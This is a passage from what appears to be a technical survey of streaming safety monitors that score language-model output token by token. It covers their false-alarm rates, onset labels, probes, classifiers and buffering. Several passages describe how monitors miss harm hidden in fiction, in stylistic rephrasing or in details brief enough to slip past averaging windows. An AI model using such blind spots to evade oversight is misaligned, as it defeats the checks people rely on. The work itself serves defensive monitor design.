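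The same study also tested probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Two of them had AUROCs above 0.99, but on Apertus the median first alarm came 172 tokens before the onset, and on Mistral-7B it came 108 tokens after. De Negri and colleagues therefore propose fixing each monitor's threshold in advance on separate data and reporting how long before or after the onset its alarms come. They recommend this for harmful content too, but haven't yet tried it on such content.

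### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks a harmless story 40 times has 40 chances to misjudge it. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm, and n checks are independent, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per check and makes 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per check. If the monitor checks all 4,000 tokens separately, a rate of only 0.01% per check is enough to reach 33%.

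In practice, checks on the same story are not independent. The checks at tokens 1,000 and 1,100 cover almost the same text, so a monitor that wrongly flags a grim scene as dangerous at the first will probably do so again at the second. The chance of at least one false alarm in a story would be 1% if all 40 checks always agreed, 33% if they were independent, and 40% if no story ever had more than one false alarm. Because errors tend to repeat, the true figure usually lies between 1% and 33%.

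Correlation also concentrates false alarms in certain stories. Suppose that nine in ten stories are mild and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, while the tenth is a dark thriller with a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%. If checks within each story are otherwise independent, about 13% of all stories trigger a false alarm, compared with 33% if every story had the average rate. But false alarms occur in 4% of the mild stories and 98% of the thrillers. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that the monitor was tolerable, even though it interrupted nearly every thriller.

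A common way to reduce false alarms is to require two alarms in a row. The streaming classifier in Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags a response only after two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. Over 40 independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, this rule would cut the chance of a false alarm from 33% to about 0.4%. The benefit is smaller when errors are correlated, because a monitor that consistently mistakes a harmless scene for a harmful one will raise both alarms.

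A more reliable approach is to count false alarms over whole responses. Schirmer and colleagues choose the monitor's threshold so that

[n / (n + 1)] · F + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of safe responses in a calibration set, F is the share of them in which the monitor raises an alarm anywhere, and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 100 safe stories and a limit of 5%, the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most four. The method treats each story as a single trial, so the checks within a story don't have to be independent. It assumes that the calibration stories resemble those the monitor will check in use, so a threshold set on short chat answers has no guarantee of holding for a 4,000-token thriller.

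A classifier that does well on complete responses can still flag many safe ones when it checks them sentence by sentence. Yu and colleagues tested several safety classifiers on StreamSafe, a dataset they built for monitoring responses as they are written. On complete responses, WildGuard-7B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.4%. When it judged the same kind of material sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of safe responses at least once. LlamaGuard3-8B had an F1 score of 91.8% on complete responses and flagged 59% of safe responses when judging by sentence. Some of the safe responses answer potentially harmful queries, so they are probably harder to judge than ordinary fiction. WildGuard and LlamaGuard also come from a tradition of classifiers that judge finished text, and an unfinished answer can look worse than a complete one.

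False alarms are also more common in longer responses. In *TRACE* (2026), most false alarms on one dataset fell in the longest fifth of safe responses. De Negri and colleagues found something similar for repetition, where every probe flagged more tokens of a healthy response the longer it ran. Having more tokens to check explains only part of that increase, because each token also became more likely to trigger a flag.

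### Marking the onset

Detection delay is only as good as the onset it starts from. Four careful judges could read the same 4,000-token story and give the monitor four different results:

| Where the judge places the onset | Token | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the general explanation | 2,201 | 899 |
| Start of the aunt's answer | 2,930 | 170 |
| The dose | 2,985 | 115 |
| Nowhere, because the dose is wrong | none | false alarm |

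The best-known public test of timing is part of Qwen3GuardTest, which accompanies the Qwen3Guard classifiers. Its location subset has 813 unsafe responses. The Qwen Team split each response into sentences, and human annotators marked the first one where the content became unsafe or controversial. The team used sentences because annotators often disagreed about individual tokens. It dropped responses with inconsistent labels and labelled another 569 responses that include the model's hidden reasoning.

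Marking the sentence where drift begins does not show exactly where in the sentence it starts, because the first few words are often neutral. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, late if it comes afterwards, and a miss if it never comes. This is a sensible use of the labels, but in a long sentence an alarm can count as on time even if it comes after a harmful detail such as a dose.

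The bigger limitation is that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, which leaves only about 73 in which harm starts later, so the subset barely tests late onset. It also contains no safe responses, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first token of every response would be on time in all 813 cases without a false alarm. Because precision is automatically 100%, the F1 scores reported on this subset give no information beyond recall. For example, a recall of 95.1% becomes an F1 of 97.5%. Kavumba and colleagues measure false alarms on a different dataset.

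Dropping the inconsistent labels makes the test cleaner but less representative of drift. Annotators are most likely to disagree when a response turns harmful gradually, and those responses are the most needed for studying drift. The difficulty extends to other kinds of failure. People apparently find it easier to agree that a response has failed than to agree on where the failure began. When De Negri and colleagues had people check an AI judge's labels for repetition loops, the reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but kept the judge's starting point in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases.

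An automatic rule can mark the onset of harm consistently. To label the training data for their streaming classifier, the Qwen Team cut each unsafe response after every token and had several models continue it. They placed the onset at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge found the text up to that point unsafe, without guessing what would follow. In the pharmacist's chapter, most continuations might supply a dose as soon as the nephew asks for one, but his question alone is harmless, so the second condition would delay the onset until his aunt answers. The result still depends on which models write the continuations and how the judge defines harm.

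Kavumba and colleagues avoid marking an onset in their training data. For each prefix they estimate

V(x, y₁ … y_t) = E[harm score of the completed response]

by sampling 16 continuations, four from each of four models, and averaging a judge's scores. This is essentially the expected harm h_t in Young's theory of the harm horizon, estimated by sampling. It can rise gradually, which suits drift better than a single boundary. If 12 of the 16 continuations after the nephew's question are harmful, V is 0.75 before any operational detail has appeared.

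The researchers sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe responses in their data came from such prompts. FineHarm, a dataset for detecting harm token by token, also draws on collections built for general safety testing, not on long stories. Either method could label unprompted drift, but someone would first have to collect examples of it.

### Longer responses and longer conversations

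Some evidence suggests that harm becomes more common as responses get longer. In *TrustLDM*, Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion language models, which start from a blank response of fixed length and fill in its tokens in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. With only the user's request as input, about 1% of responses were harmful at 128 or 256 tokens, compared with about 14% at 1,024. They suggest that longer responses give more opportunities for unsafe drift.

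The increase is hard to explain only by longer responses having more chances to become harmful. If a response of 256 tokens has a 1% chance of becoming harmful, and each further block of 256 tokens adds the same independent risk, a response of 1,024 tokens should be harmful about 4% of the time. The risk per token may therefore rise with length, or something else may change. However, the 1% figure may be imprecise because one of the two sets of requests has only 50, and a starting rate of 3.7% would be enough to reach 14%.

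The experiment also didn't measure drift in the sense used here, because Mo and colleagues labelled whole responses and didn't record where harm began. All the requests were openly harmful, so the longer responses may have complied more often from their first sentence. A diffusion model's response length is fixed in advance, so changing it changes the task from the outset, which isn't true of a model that generates one token at a time. The text at 1,024 tokens was sometimes repetitive or meaningless, and GPT-4o was the only judge. A similar experiment with ordinary models and harmless story requests would be much more informative.

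Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found a larger decline, but across turns. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 judged every reply. The share of safe replies depended on the model and the request:

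| Position in the conversation | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| First reply (depth 1) | 85–100% |
| Sixth reply (depth 11) | 38–61% |
| 51st reply (depth 101) | 15–44% |

That study measures depth by counting messages from both the user and the model, not tokens. Its simulated user keeps pushing for harmful material, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often the thriller will go wrong.

As the conversations went on, the classifier tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer, while it rated the assistant's replies as increasingly unsafe. This finding is relevant to long responses because it suggests that earlier requests and concessions influenced later replies, much as a prefix influences the tokens that follow it. Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this interpretation because a message can pass the classifier and still pursue a harmful aim indirectly. The classifier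 may also have judged replies more harshly because of the conversation around them. Salmani and Lewis didn't vary the content of the conversation history separately from its length, so their results can't show which of the two matters.

### Automated judges and fiction

Nearly all of these measurements rely on an automated judge, and fiction is hard for such a judge to assess. GPT-5 was an unreliable judge even of the short responses in the study by Hu and colleagues. A long thriller is likely to be harder to judge because any harmful passage is a small part of the text.

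*GLiGuard* (2026) tested a safety classifier on prompts and found two main patterns in its errors. False alarms often came from dangerous-looking words used without harmful intent, and misses often came from harmful requests set in elaborate fiction. If judges of responses make the same errors, they will flag a harmless murder scene and overlook a real recipe for something dangerous in a character's dialogue. Some of the classifier's apparent errors were cases where the official label was debatable.

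A safety judge's verdict can change with the style of a response even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested judges on a standard set of examples in several styles, including storytelling. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that minor changes of style can substantially raise the share of harmful text that judges miss. Length may also affect the verdict. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), longer responses tended to receive higher harmfulness scores, even among refusals alone, though the study didn't vary length independently. If measured harm rises as a response gets longer, part of the rise could therefore come from the judge.

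Giving the judge better instructions, for example that gore is acceptable and working doses are not, may not solve the problem. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general and specialized judges. The judges could use new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe or unsafe. A judge that already treats poison as unsafe may keep doing so whatever the instructions say. Asking it to quote the exact words that someone could act on would at least let a person check the verdict quickly.

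Even a good judge is unreliable when drift is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 stories contain operational detail, and that a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 585 stories, of which 90 are real cases. Counting the flags would give a drift rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%. Researchers can correct the estimate if they know the judge's error rates very accurately. But if the judge actually flags 6% of harmless stories and the researcher assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is still more than twice the true rate.

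People could read all 585 flagged stories and remove the false alarms. Finding the ten cases the judge missed would take far more work, because they are scattered among the 9,415 stories it passed. A random sample of 500 of those stories would more likely than not include none of the ten.

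## Monitors that score a response while it is being written

A streaming monitor must score a story from only the part written so far, usually within milliseconds. Developers have published several since 2025, which differ mainly in what the monitor reads and the kind of label it was trained on. Nearly all of the test data are responses to harmful requests, so the published scores measure how well a monitor detects a model complying with such a request. They are only indirect evidence of how well it would detect the pharmacist's chapter going wrong.

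### From a score to an alarm

After each new token, a monitor takes in the user's request x and the response so far, and returns a score between 0 and 1:

c_t = P(harmful | x, y₁ … y_t)

Many monitors are separate language models, usually smaller than the one they monitor, that output this score instead of a next token. Others are probes, which calculate the score from activations the writing model has already computed.

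The simplest rule raises an alarm as soon as c_t reaches a threshold θ. A single misjudged word can then end a story, so developers usually require more evidence. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens that reach the threshold and raises the alarm at the k-th one. With its monitor, increasing k raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

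Their count never resets, so false alarms become more likely as a response gets longer. The safe responses in their dataset average only about 216 words. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one token in 400, at random, and k is 10. A 300-token answer would get 0.75 flags on average and almost never reach ten. A 4,000-token story would average ten flags and have about a 54% chance of a false alarm. Requiring two flagged tokens in a row, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard does, would stop only about 2.5% of such stories. Real errors cluster in the same passages, so the actual rate under this rule would be higher than 2.5%.

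Speed also limits how these monitors can be designed. The Qwen Team simulated a classifier that rereads the response from the start after every 32 new tokens. For a 4,000-token story, it would run 125 checks and read 252,000 tokens, 63 times the length of the story. A streaming monitor keeps its earlier computation and processes each token once, so its total work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

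### Why labels for whole responses are not enough

Most safety datasets label each response as a whole, and copying that label onto every token causes trouble. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain the problem with two responses that begin identically. Suppose two versions of the pharmacist's chapter share their first 2,929 tokens. In one, the aunt then tells her nephew the dose, and in the other she refuses. Each shared token gets the label 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. If the monitor gives such a token the score c, its loss over both versions is

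−log c − log(1 − c)

which is lowest at c = 0.5. The monitor therefore learns to treat the rain on the shop window as an even bet.

As a forecast, a score of 0.5 would be correct if half of all such chapters turned harmful. But training sets contain far more harm than ordinary use does. In Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset, 44% of responses are harmful, while presumably only a tiny share of requested thrillers drift.

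Another shortcut, applying a classifier trained on complete responses to unfinished ones, caused many false alarms in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Li and colleagues measured the same effect in detectors built on one 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Test | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete responses | Complete responses | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Complete responses | Text as it grows | 36.8% | 1.6% |
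| Token labels | Text as it grows | 2.3% | 2.8% |

False alarms rose more for some models than for others. For ModernBERT, a smaller model, the share of safe responses flagged rose only from 3.1% to 9.3%.

### Labels for words and sentences

The detector in the last row is the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). To train it, Li and colleagues needed labels for individual words in about 29,000 responses. They first tried comparing the probabilities that an uncensored model and an aligned model gave to each token, and then tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. Neither method gave reasonable labels. Finally, they had a language model label whole sentences, and they labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful and all other words as not harmful.

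This takes little effort but is crude. If the aunt says "[dose] in his evening tea", the word "tea" gets a harmful label, but the number in the dose may not, since numerals are not among the word classes named in the paper.

To make up for noisy token labels, SCM also learns from the label of the whole response. During training, a second scorer looks at the last token and estimates whether the complete response is harmful. A further term in the loss rewards agreement between the two scorers. If the response score is r and the highest token score is m, the term is −log P, with

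P = 1 − r + r · m

Suppose the response score is 0.9. If the highest token score is 0.2, P is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9, P rises to 0.91 and the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty therefore trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score when the response is harmful. When the monitor is in use, developers drop the second scorer and keep only the token scores.

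On FineHarm's own test set, the largest SCM reached an average F1 of 97.5% over safe and harmful responses. It raised an alarm after 18% of the response on average, and it flagged more than 80% of the harmful responses within the first 30%. Harmful words are spread roughly evenly through FineHarm's harmful responses, so SCM had many to detect early on. These results don't show how quickly it would react to harm that begins three quarters of the way through a story.

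In FineHarm, the request also strongly predicts whether the response is harmful. Of the responses to prompts with harmful intent, 68% are harmful, compared with 1.6% of the others. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses answer prompts without harmful intent. Since SCM takes the prompt as input, it could learn that an innocent request almost never leads to a harmful response. A monitor that relies on this pattern will be least likely to flag harm in the cases that count as drift, where the request is innocent but the response becomes harmful.

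The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on a different kind of token label. It used its automatic rule to find the onset, then labelled that token and every later one as unsafe or controversial. The monitor is a Qwen3 language model with two classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's request and one for each token of the response. Both classifiers return a risk level and a harm category. "Controversial" counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

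In its timing test, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged its first token within the sentence that annotators had chosen, usually the first, in about 86% of the responses they marked. Its timing was weaker on responses that included hidden reasoning, where it detected harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. On ordinary classification tests, it scored about two points below the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete text.

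For fiction, the safety policy behind the labels may matter more than the timing. The Qwen Team's violence category covers both detailed instructions for violent acts and depictions of violence. A monitor could apply this policy correctly by flagging a murder scene and still be useless to a thriller writer. A developer could switch to loose mode, but that would also let through some borderline instructions.

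### Monitors that read internal states

Token labels are expensive, and *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor can work without them. A classifier that judges complete responses must build up its judgment as it processes the text, so its activations at individual tokens should already contain signs of harm. The researchers look for these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

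The method needs only a set of responses labelled safe or unsafe as a whole. For each response, it records the highest activation that each feature reaches at any token. It then scores feature j by how well those peaks separate the two groups:

s_j = (mean among unsafe − mean among safe) / (standard deviation among unsafe + standard deviation among safe)

NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. During generation, it multiplies each feature's activation at the current token by its score s_j and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. To cover a new kind of harm, a developer can repeat this selection without training a new monitor. The features come from an existing safety classifier, which still has to run alongside the model that writes the response. The method also worked with features from an ordinary language model.

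On three sets of responses, NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best of the other streaming monitors. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a later monitor from Alibaba's AAIG group, also retests several earlier ones. In those tests, NExT-Guard's average F1 on responses was only 63.4%, and it flagged 44% of safe responses from two test sets that resemble unsafe material.

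Most of that decline comes from test sets that Fang and colleagues hadn't used. On the three test sets with the same names as theirs, the average in the new comparison was 78%. The worst result was an F1 of 18% on XSTest, which contains harmless responses with alarming vocabulary. Alibaba also had to choose NExT-Guard's settings itself because no official ones were available, and it took the features from a general language model instead of a safety classifier. Even so, a score that depends on a few features at a single token seems likely to react to dangerous words regardless of how the text uses them, including the many in a crime novel.

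At each token, PGuard reads activations from several layers of the model that is writing the response. It combines them with weights that depend on the token, since signs of harm may appear at different depths. A small classifier then outputs a probability for each category of harm. This method reuses computation the model has already done and leaves the model unchanged.

One version judges each token's activations separately, while two others carry a memory from token to token. One of these keeps running averages:

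m_t = α · h_t + (1 − α) · m_{t−1}

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and α sets how quickly the weight on earlier tokens decays. PGuard keeps several such averages, some over short spans of tokens and some over long ones. The other version uses a small recurrent network, which learns what information to keep from earlier tokens.

Memory generally helped the monitors detect harmful responses. On one 9-billion-parameter model, average F1 rose from 79.5% without memory to 86.0% with the recurrent network. Scores also became steadier. Among responses that the running-average versions flagged, about 93% contained a run of at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5, compared with 60% to 69% for the versions without memory. This seems promising for detecting a slow slide into harm, because the evidence may be spread over several sentences. But memory of a scene with corpses and poison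 bottles might also make the monitor more suspicious of a harmless one that follows.

PGuard's training data labels segments of a response, rather than single tokens or the whole response. Training applies each label near the end of its segment, when the monitor has processed the text that justifies it. To save computation, a developer can update the memory at every token but produce a score only every ten tokens. On a 122-billion-parameter model, PGuard reduced output speed by 0.8% to 2.3%, depending on the version and the length of the input. Running a second large model as a guard could raise total resource use to as much as 2.7 times that of the original model alone.

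Alibaba's tests put four streaming monitors side by side. The second column of results uses safe responses from XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets designed to provoke false alarms, and the third uses ordinary harmless responses:

| Monitor | Average F1 on responses | Provocative safe responses flagged | Ordinary responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCM (7B) | 78.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 83.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
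| NExT-Guard (on Qwen3-8B) | 63.4% | 44.1% | 4.3% |
| PGuard (running averages, on Qwen3-8B) | 85.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

PGuard detected harmful responses most reliably, but Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged far fewer safe ones. A writing-tool developer might reasonably prefer Qwen3Guard-Stream if the policy on violence could be changed. SCM still scored 97.3% on FineHarm, so most of its decline occurred on data unlike its training set.

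False-alarm rates also vary between studies of the same monitor. Alibaba found that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.8% of safe XSTest responses, while Kavumba and colleagues found 4.6% for the same model size and mode. The two groups may have used different sets of XSTest responses.

*PGuard* reports that 86% of the harmful responses it detected set off an alarm within the first tenth of their length. As with SCM, the figure excludes harmful responses that the monitor missed and is measured from the start of the response instead of from the onset.

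### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has described a monitor for its Claude models in unusual detail. The monitor is a constitutional classifier, a type of safeguard trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The list in Anthropic's experiments concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it may well not cover the pharmacist's chapter, in which somebody kills a man with medicines.

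The previous generation had one classifier for the user's request and another for the response alone. Red-teamers, whom Anthropic invited to break the system, found harmful responses that the second classifier missed because they looked harmless without the request. For example, "the second one, but twice as much" could refer to sugar or poison. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request and then checks the response in small batches of tokens, using the whole conversation as context. They found it worked well enough without the old response classifier.

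The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered, each in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but the counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

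Giving a classifier the conversation as well as the response clearly helps against users who disguise a request, but its value for catching drift is less certain. If the user asked for a thriller, that context could stop the classifier from flagging a fictional murder, but it could also make the classifier less likely to flag the story when it drifts into harmful instructions.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier checked all traffic and passed on only the roughly 10% that it flagged. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal. But it must miss very little, since the second stage never checks what the first lets through.

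In the final system, a probe replaces the lightweight classifier. It reads the activations of the Claude model that is writing the response, at every layer, and computes a single weighted sum, z_t, for each token. A positive z_t means harm is more likely than not. The probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

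A probe that looks at one token at a time is jumpy, so the researchers average its outputs over the last 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens in a murder scene have z = −3 and one alarming word has z = 13. The average is −2, so the one word doesn't make the scene look harmful. Averaging also delays detection. If z rises from −3 to 2 when harmful content begins and stays there, the average becomes positive only at the tenth harmful token. A very brief operational detail, such as a name and a number, can fit into fewer than ten tokens, so it could be written before the average becomes positive. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

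The averaging doesn't solve the problem of whole-response labels, which the probe also learns from. For that, the researchers changed how much each position counts in the loss. Position t gets the weight

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Take a harmful response with 100 quiet positions at z̄ = −4 and ten at z̄ = 4. The ten receive 99.7% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the harmless beginning as harmless. In a safe response, one false peak at z̄ = 2 among 100 positions at −4 would get about 80% of the weight, and training would push it down hard. This suits a monitor that acts on its first alarm, because one false peak is enough to interrupt a safe story.

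On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through fewer harmful responses than the low-compute classifier and almost as few as the better classifier. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The averaging and the weighting each improved the results, and the best version used both.

The final system runs the probe on everything. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

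z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. When the final system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the classifier.

Published cost and refusal figures for these systems can look contradictory because they use different baselines. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with the cost of the old pair of classifiers set at 100:

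| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter public account, instead uses the original 2025 system as its baseline. That system added 23.7% to computing costs and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The account says the new system would add about 1% to computing costs if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

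The refusal figures are harder to reconcile. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05%, measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, as an 87% drop from the original system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the final system refused slightly more often than the two intermediate ones. The last step therefore mainly reduced the computation needed. The single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is too little evidence to show that the final system was also harder to break.

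At a rate of 0.05%, only one request in 2,000 was refused. This is good evidence that a monitor can run on ordinary traffic without constant false alarms, at least when it covers a narrow set of very serious harms. A monitor that also covered the kinds of crime common in thrillers would probably raise more false alarms.

### Judging the text and forecasting what comes next

Qwen3Guard-Stream learned to recognize when a response has already become unsafe, so it will probably not flag the nephew's question about exactly how. A monitor that predicted what is likely to follow could raise its score before the aunt answers.

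Kavumba and colleagues built such a monitor, called StreamGuard. At each position in a response, it learns to predict the average harm score of 16 sampled continuations, except at the end, where it learns to predict the response's own label. Once trained, it makes this prediction directly from the text, so it doesn't have to sample continuations while the user waits. The guardrails the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

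On the Qwen Team's timing test, StreamGuard raised an alarm on time for 92.6% of harmful responses, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. StreamGuard did better because it missed fewer responses altogether, 4.9% instead of 7.9%. Late alarms were about equally rare, at 2.5% and 2.2%. Harm usually begins in the first sentence of these responses, so there was almost no opportunity for forecasting to produce earlier alarms. On safe XSTest responses, the two monitors had nearly identical false-alarm rates, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

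A more informative comparison comes from a test of how to combine the 16 harm scores. Besides the average, Kavumba and colleagues tried the highest score, which treats a prefix as being as dangerous as its worst continuation, and the lowest, which treats it as dangerous only if every continuation is:

| Training target | On time | Late | Missed | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
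| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the target from the average to the highest score produced 2.5 more timely alarms per 100 harmful responses and 2.3 more false alarms per 100 safe ones. Because drift is rare, most of the extra alarms would be false. If one story in 1,000 drifts and the same rates apply, the change would add two or three timely alarms and about 2,300 false ones per 100,000 stories. Ordinary stories would probably trigger fewer false alarms than XSTest does, but the difference would have to be enormous to change that result.

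The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. With samples from one Llama model alone, StreamGuard raised an alarm on time for 93.8% of harmful responses and flagged 5.2% of safe ones. With samples from one Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. When a model is writing a story, the relevant continuations are the ones that model would produce, and a monitor trained on other models' continuations may forecast a different next scene.

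Fang and colleagues found that monitors trained on token labels can also raise alarms early. They had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses where the harmful part was easy to locate. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to raise alarms well before that token, while NExT-Guard's alarms came closer to it. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to the monitors overreacting to single words.

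That explanation is plausible, but all 300 responses became harmful, so an early alarm could equally be a correct forecast. To tell the two apart, researchers would need pairs of stories that share a beginning, only one of which turns harmful. A monitor that reacts to single words would stop both stories, but so would a monitor that forecasts well, if the shared beginning made harm likely enough. However, only the forecasting monitor should raise more alarms when the beginning more often leads to harm.

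In principle, a forecaster need not suffer from the steady accumulation of false alarms over a long story. Suppose that V is always the true probability that the finished story will contain operational detail, and that it starts at V₀. A standard result in probability theory then says

P(V ever reaches τ) ≤ V₀ / τ

however many times the monitor checks. If one story in 1,000 drifts and the threshold τ is 0.5, at most two stories in 1,000 will set off an alarm, and at least half of those would have turned harmful. StreamGuard is unlikely to be this accurate on fiction. Its sampled continuations all followed unsafe prompts, so it has seen little of how an innocent request can go wrong.

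Even a perfect forecaster would stop some harmless scenes. If 12 of 16 continuations after the nephew's question are harmful, stopping there also blocks the other four, which may include the better version of the chapter, where his aunt tells him and the reader never learns what she said. A monitor that judges only the text written so far would let all 16 continue past the question, but it could flag the harmful 12 only after the aunt had started to answer.

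The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. A developer who considers a released recipe nine times as bad as an interrupted story should act whenever V exceeds 0.1, even though as many as nine in ten of the interrupted stories might have stayed harmless. But if the software only steers the aunt away from answering, the writer may lose no more than a line of dialogue.

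## What happens to the text after an alarm

Developers can't reliably take text back once it has appeared on a user's screen or reached a program that saves it. An alarm therefore fully protects only against text that the model has written but the software hasn't yet sent. Developers can hold some text in a buffer for this purpose, but they must also decide what to do with the part the user has already seen.

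### How much a buffer catches

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the software always holds back the latest 50 in a buffer. This delays the first word by one second, and the text then arrives at its normal speed. If the monitor raises its alarm when the model has written 80 harmful tokens, the software can delete the last 50, which are still in the buffer, but the first 30 are already on the screen.

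For a buffer of B tokens, a writing speed of v tokens a second and k harmful tokens written by the time of the alarm,

added wait = B / v

harmful tokens shown = max(0, k − B)

In the 4,000-token version of the pharmacist's chapter, the alarm came at token 3,100, when the model had written 171 harmful tokens.

| Buffer | Added wait | Shown if k = 80 | Shown if k = 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 80 | 171 |
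| 50 tokens | 1 s | 30 | 121 |
| 171 tokens | 3.4 s | 0 | 0 |
| Whole story | 80 s | 0 | 0 |

The buffer has to be long enough for the monitor's slow alarms. If half of the alarms come after more than 80 harmful tokens, an 80-token buffer will let harmful tokens through in half of the cases the monitor detects. A buffer of any length doesn't help when the monitor misses the harm and raises no alarm.

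Software can also release text in chunks. SentGuard, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, holds back each sentence-sized unit until a classifier approves it. A 25-token sentence takes half a second to write, so the wait is short. But approval is final, so if the aunt names the substance in one sentence and gives the dose in the next, a classifier could reasonably approve the first and stop the second, and the reader would already have half the answer. A rolling 50-token buffer would still hold both sentences.

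### A guarantee for fixed patterns

A developer who can write down exactly what to block can get a firmer guarantee. Frost (2026) proves in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that a monitor can always withhold the chunk that first makes a response break a rule, as long as the rules are simple text patterns.

Each rule consists of two patterns, and a response breaks it when both have appeared anywhere in the text so far. Before releasing each new chunk, the software adds it to the text and checks the rules. If the text now contains both patterns of a rule, the software withholds the chunk and ends the response.

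The straightforward method is to reread the whole response at every chunk. Frost's monitor instead records how far each pattern has matched, and the theorem shows that it makes the same decision at every chunk as the rereading version. Word endings complicate this. In Frost's example, one rule pairs the whole words "color" and "shape". If the text so far ends in "color", the pattern for "color" matches, but if the next chunk begins with "s", the word becomes "colors" and the monitor has to withdraw the match. Rereading only the last few hundred characters wouldn't be enough, because a single pattern can span a line of any length.

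Frost also tested the software on 101,653 cases with a company's own rules and 100,345 with a public set, and found no disagreement with the rereading version. The gain in speed depends on chunk size. For a text of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the new monitor took 30 milliseconds and ordinary rereading took 97. With 512-character chunks, rereading was faster, taking 12 milliseconds to the monitor's 29.

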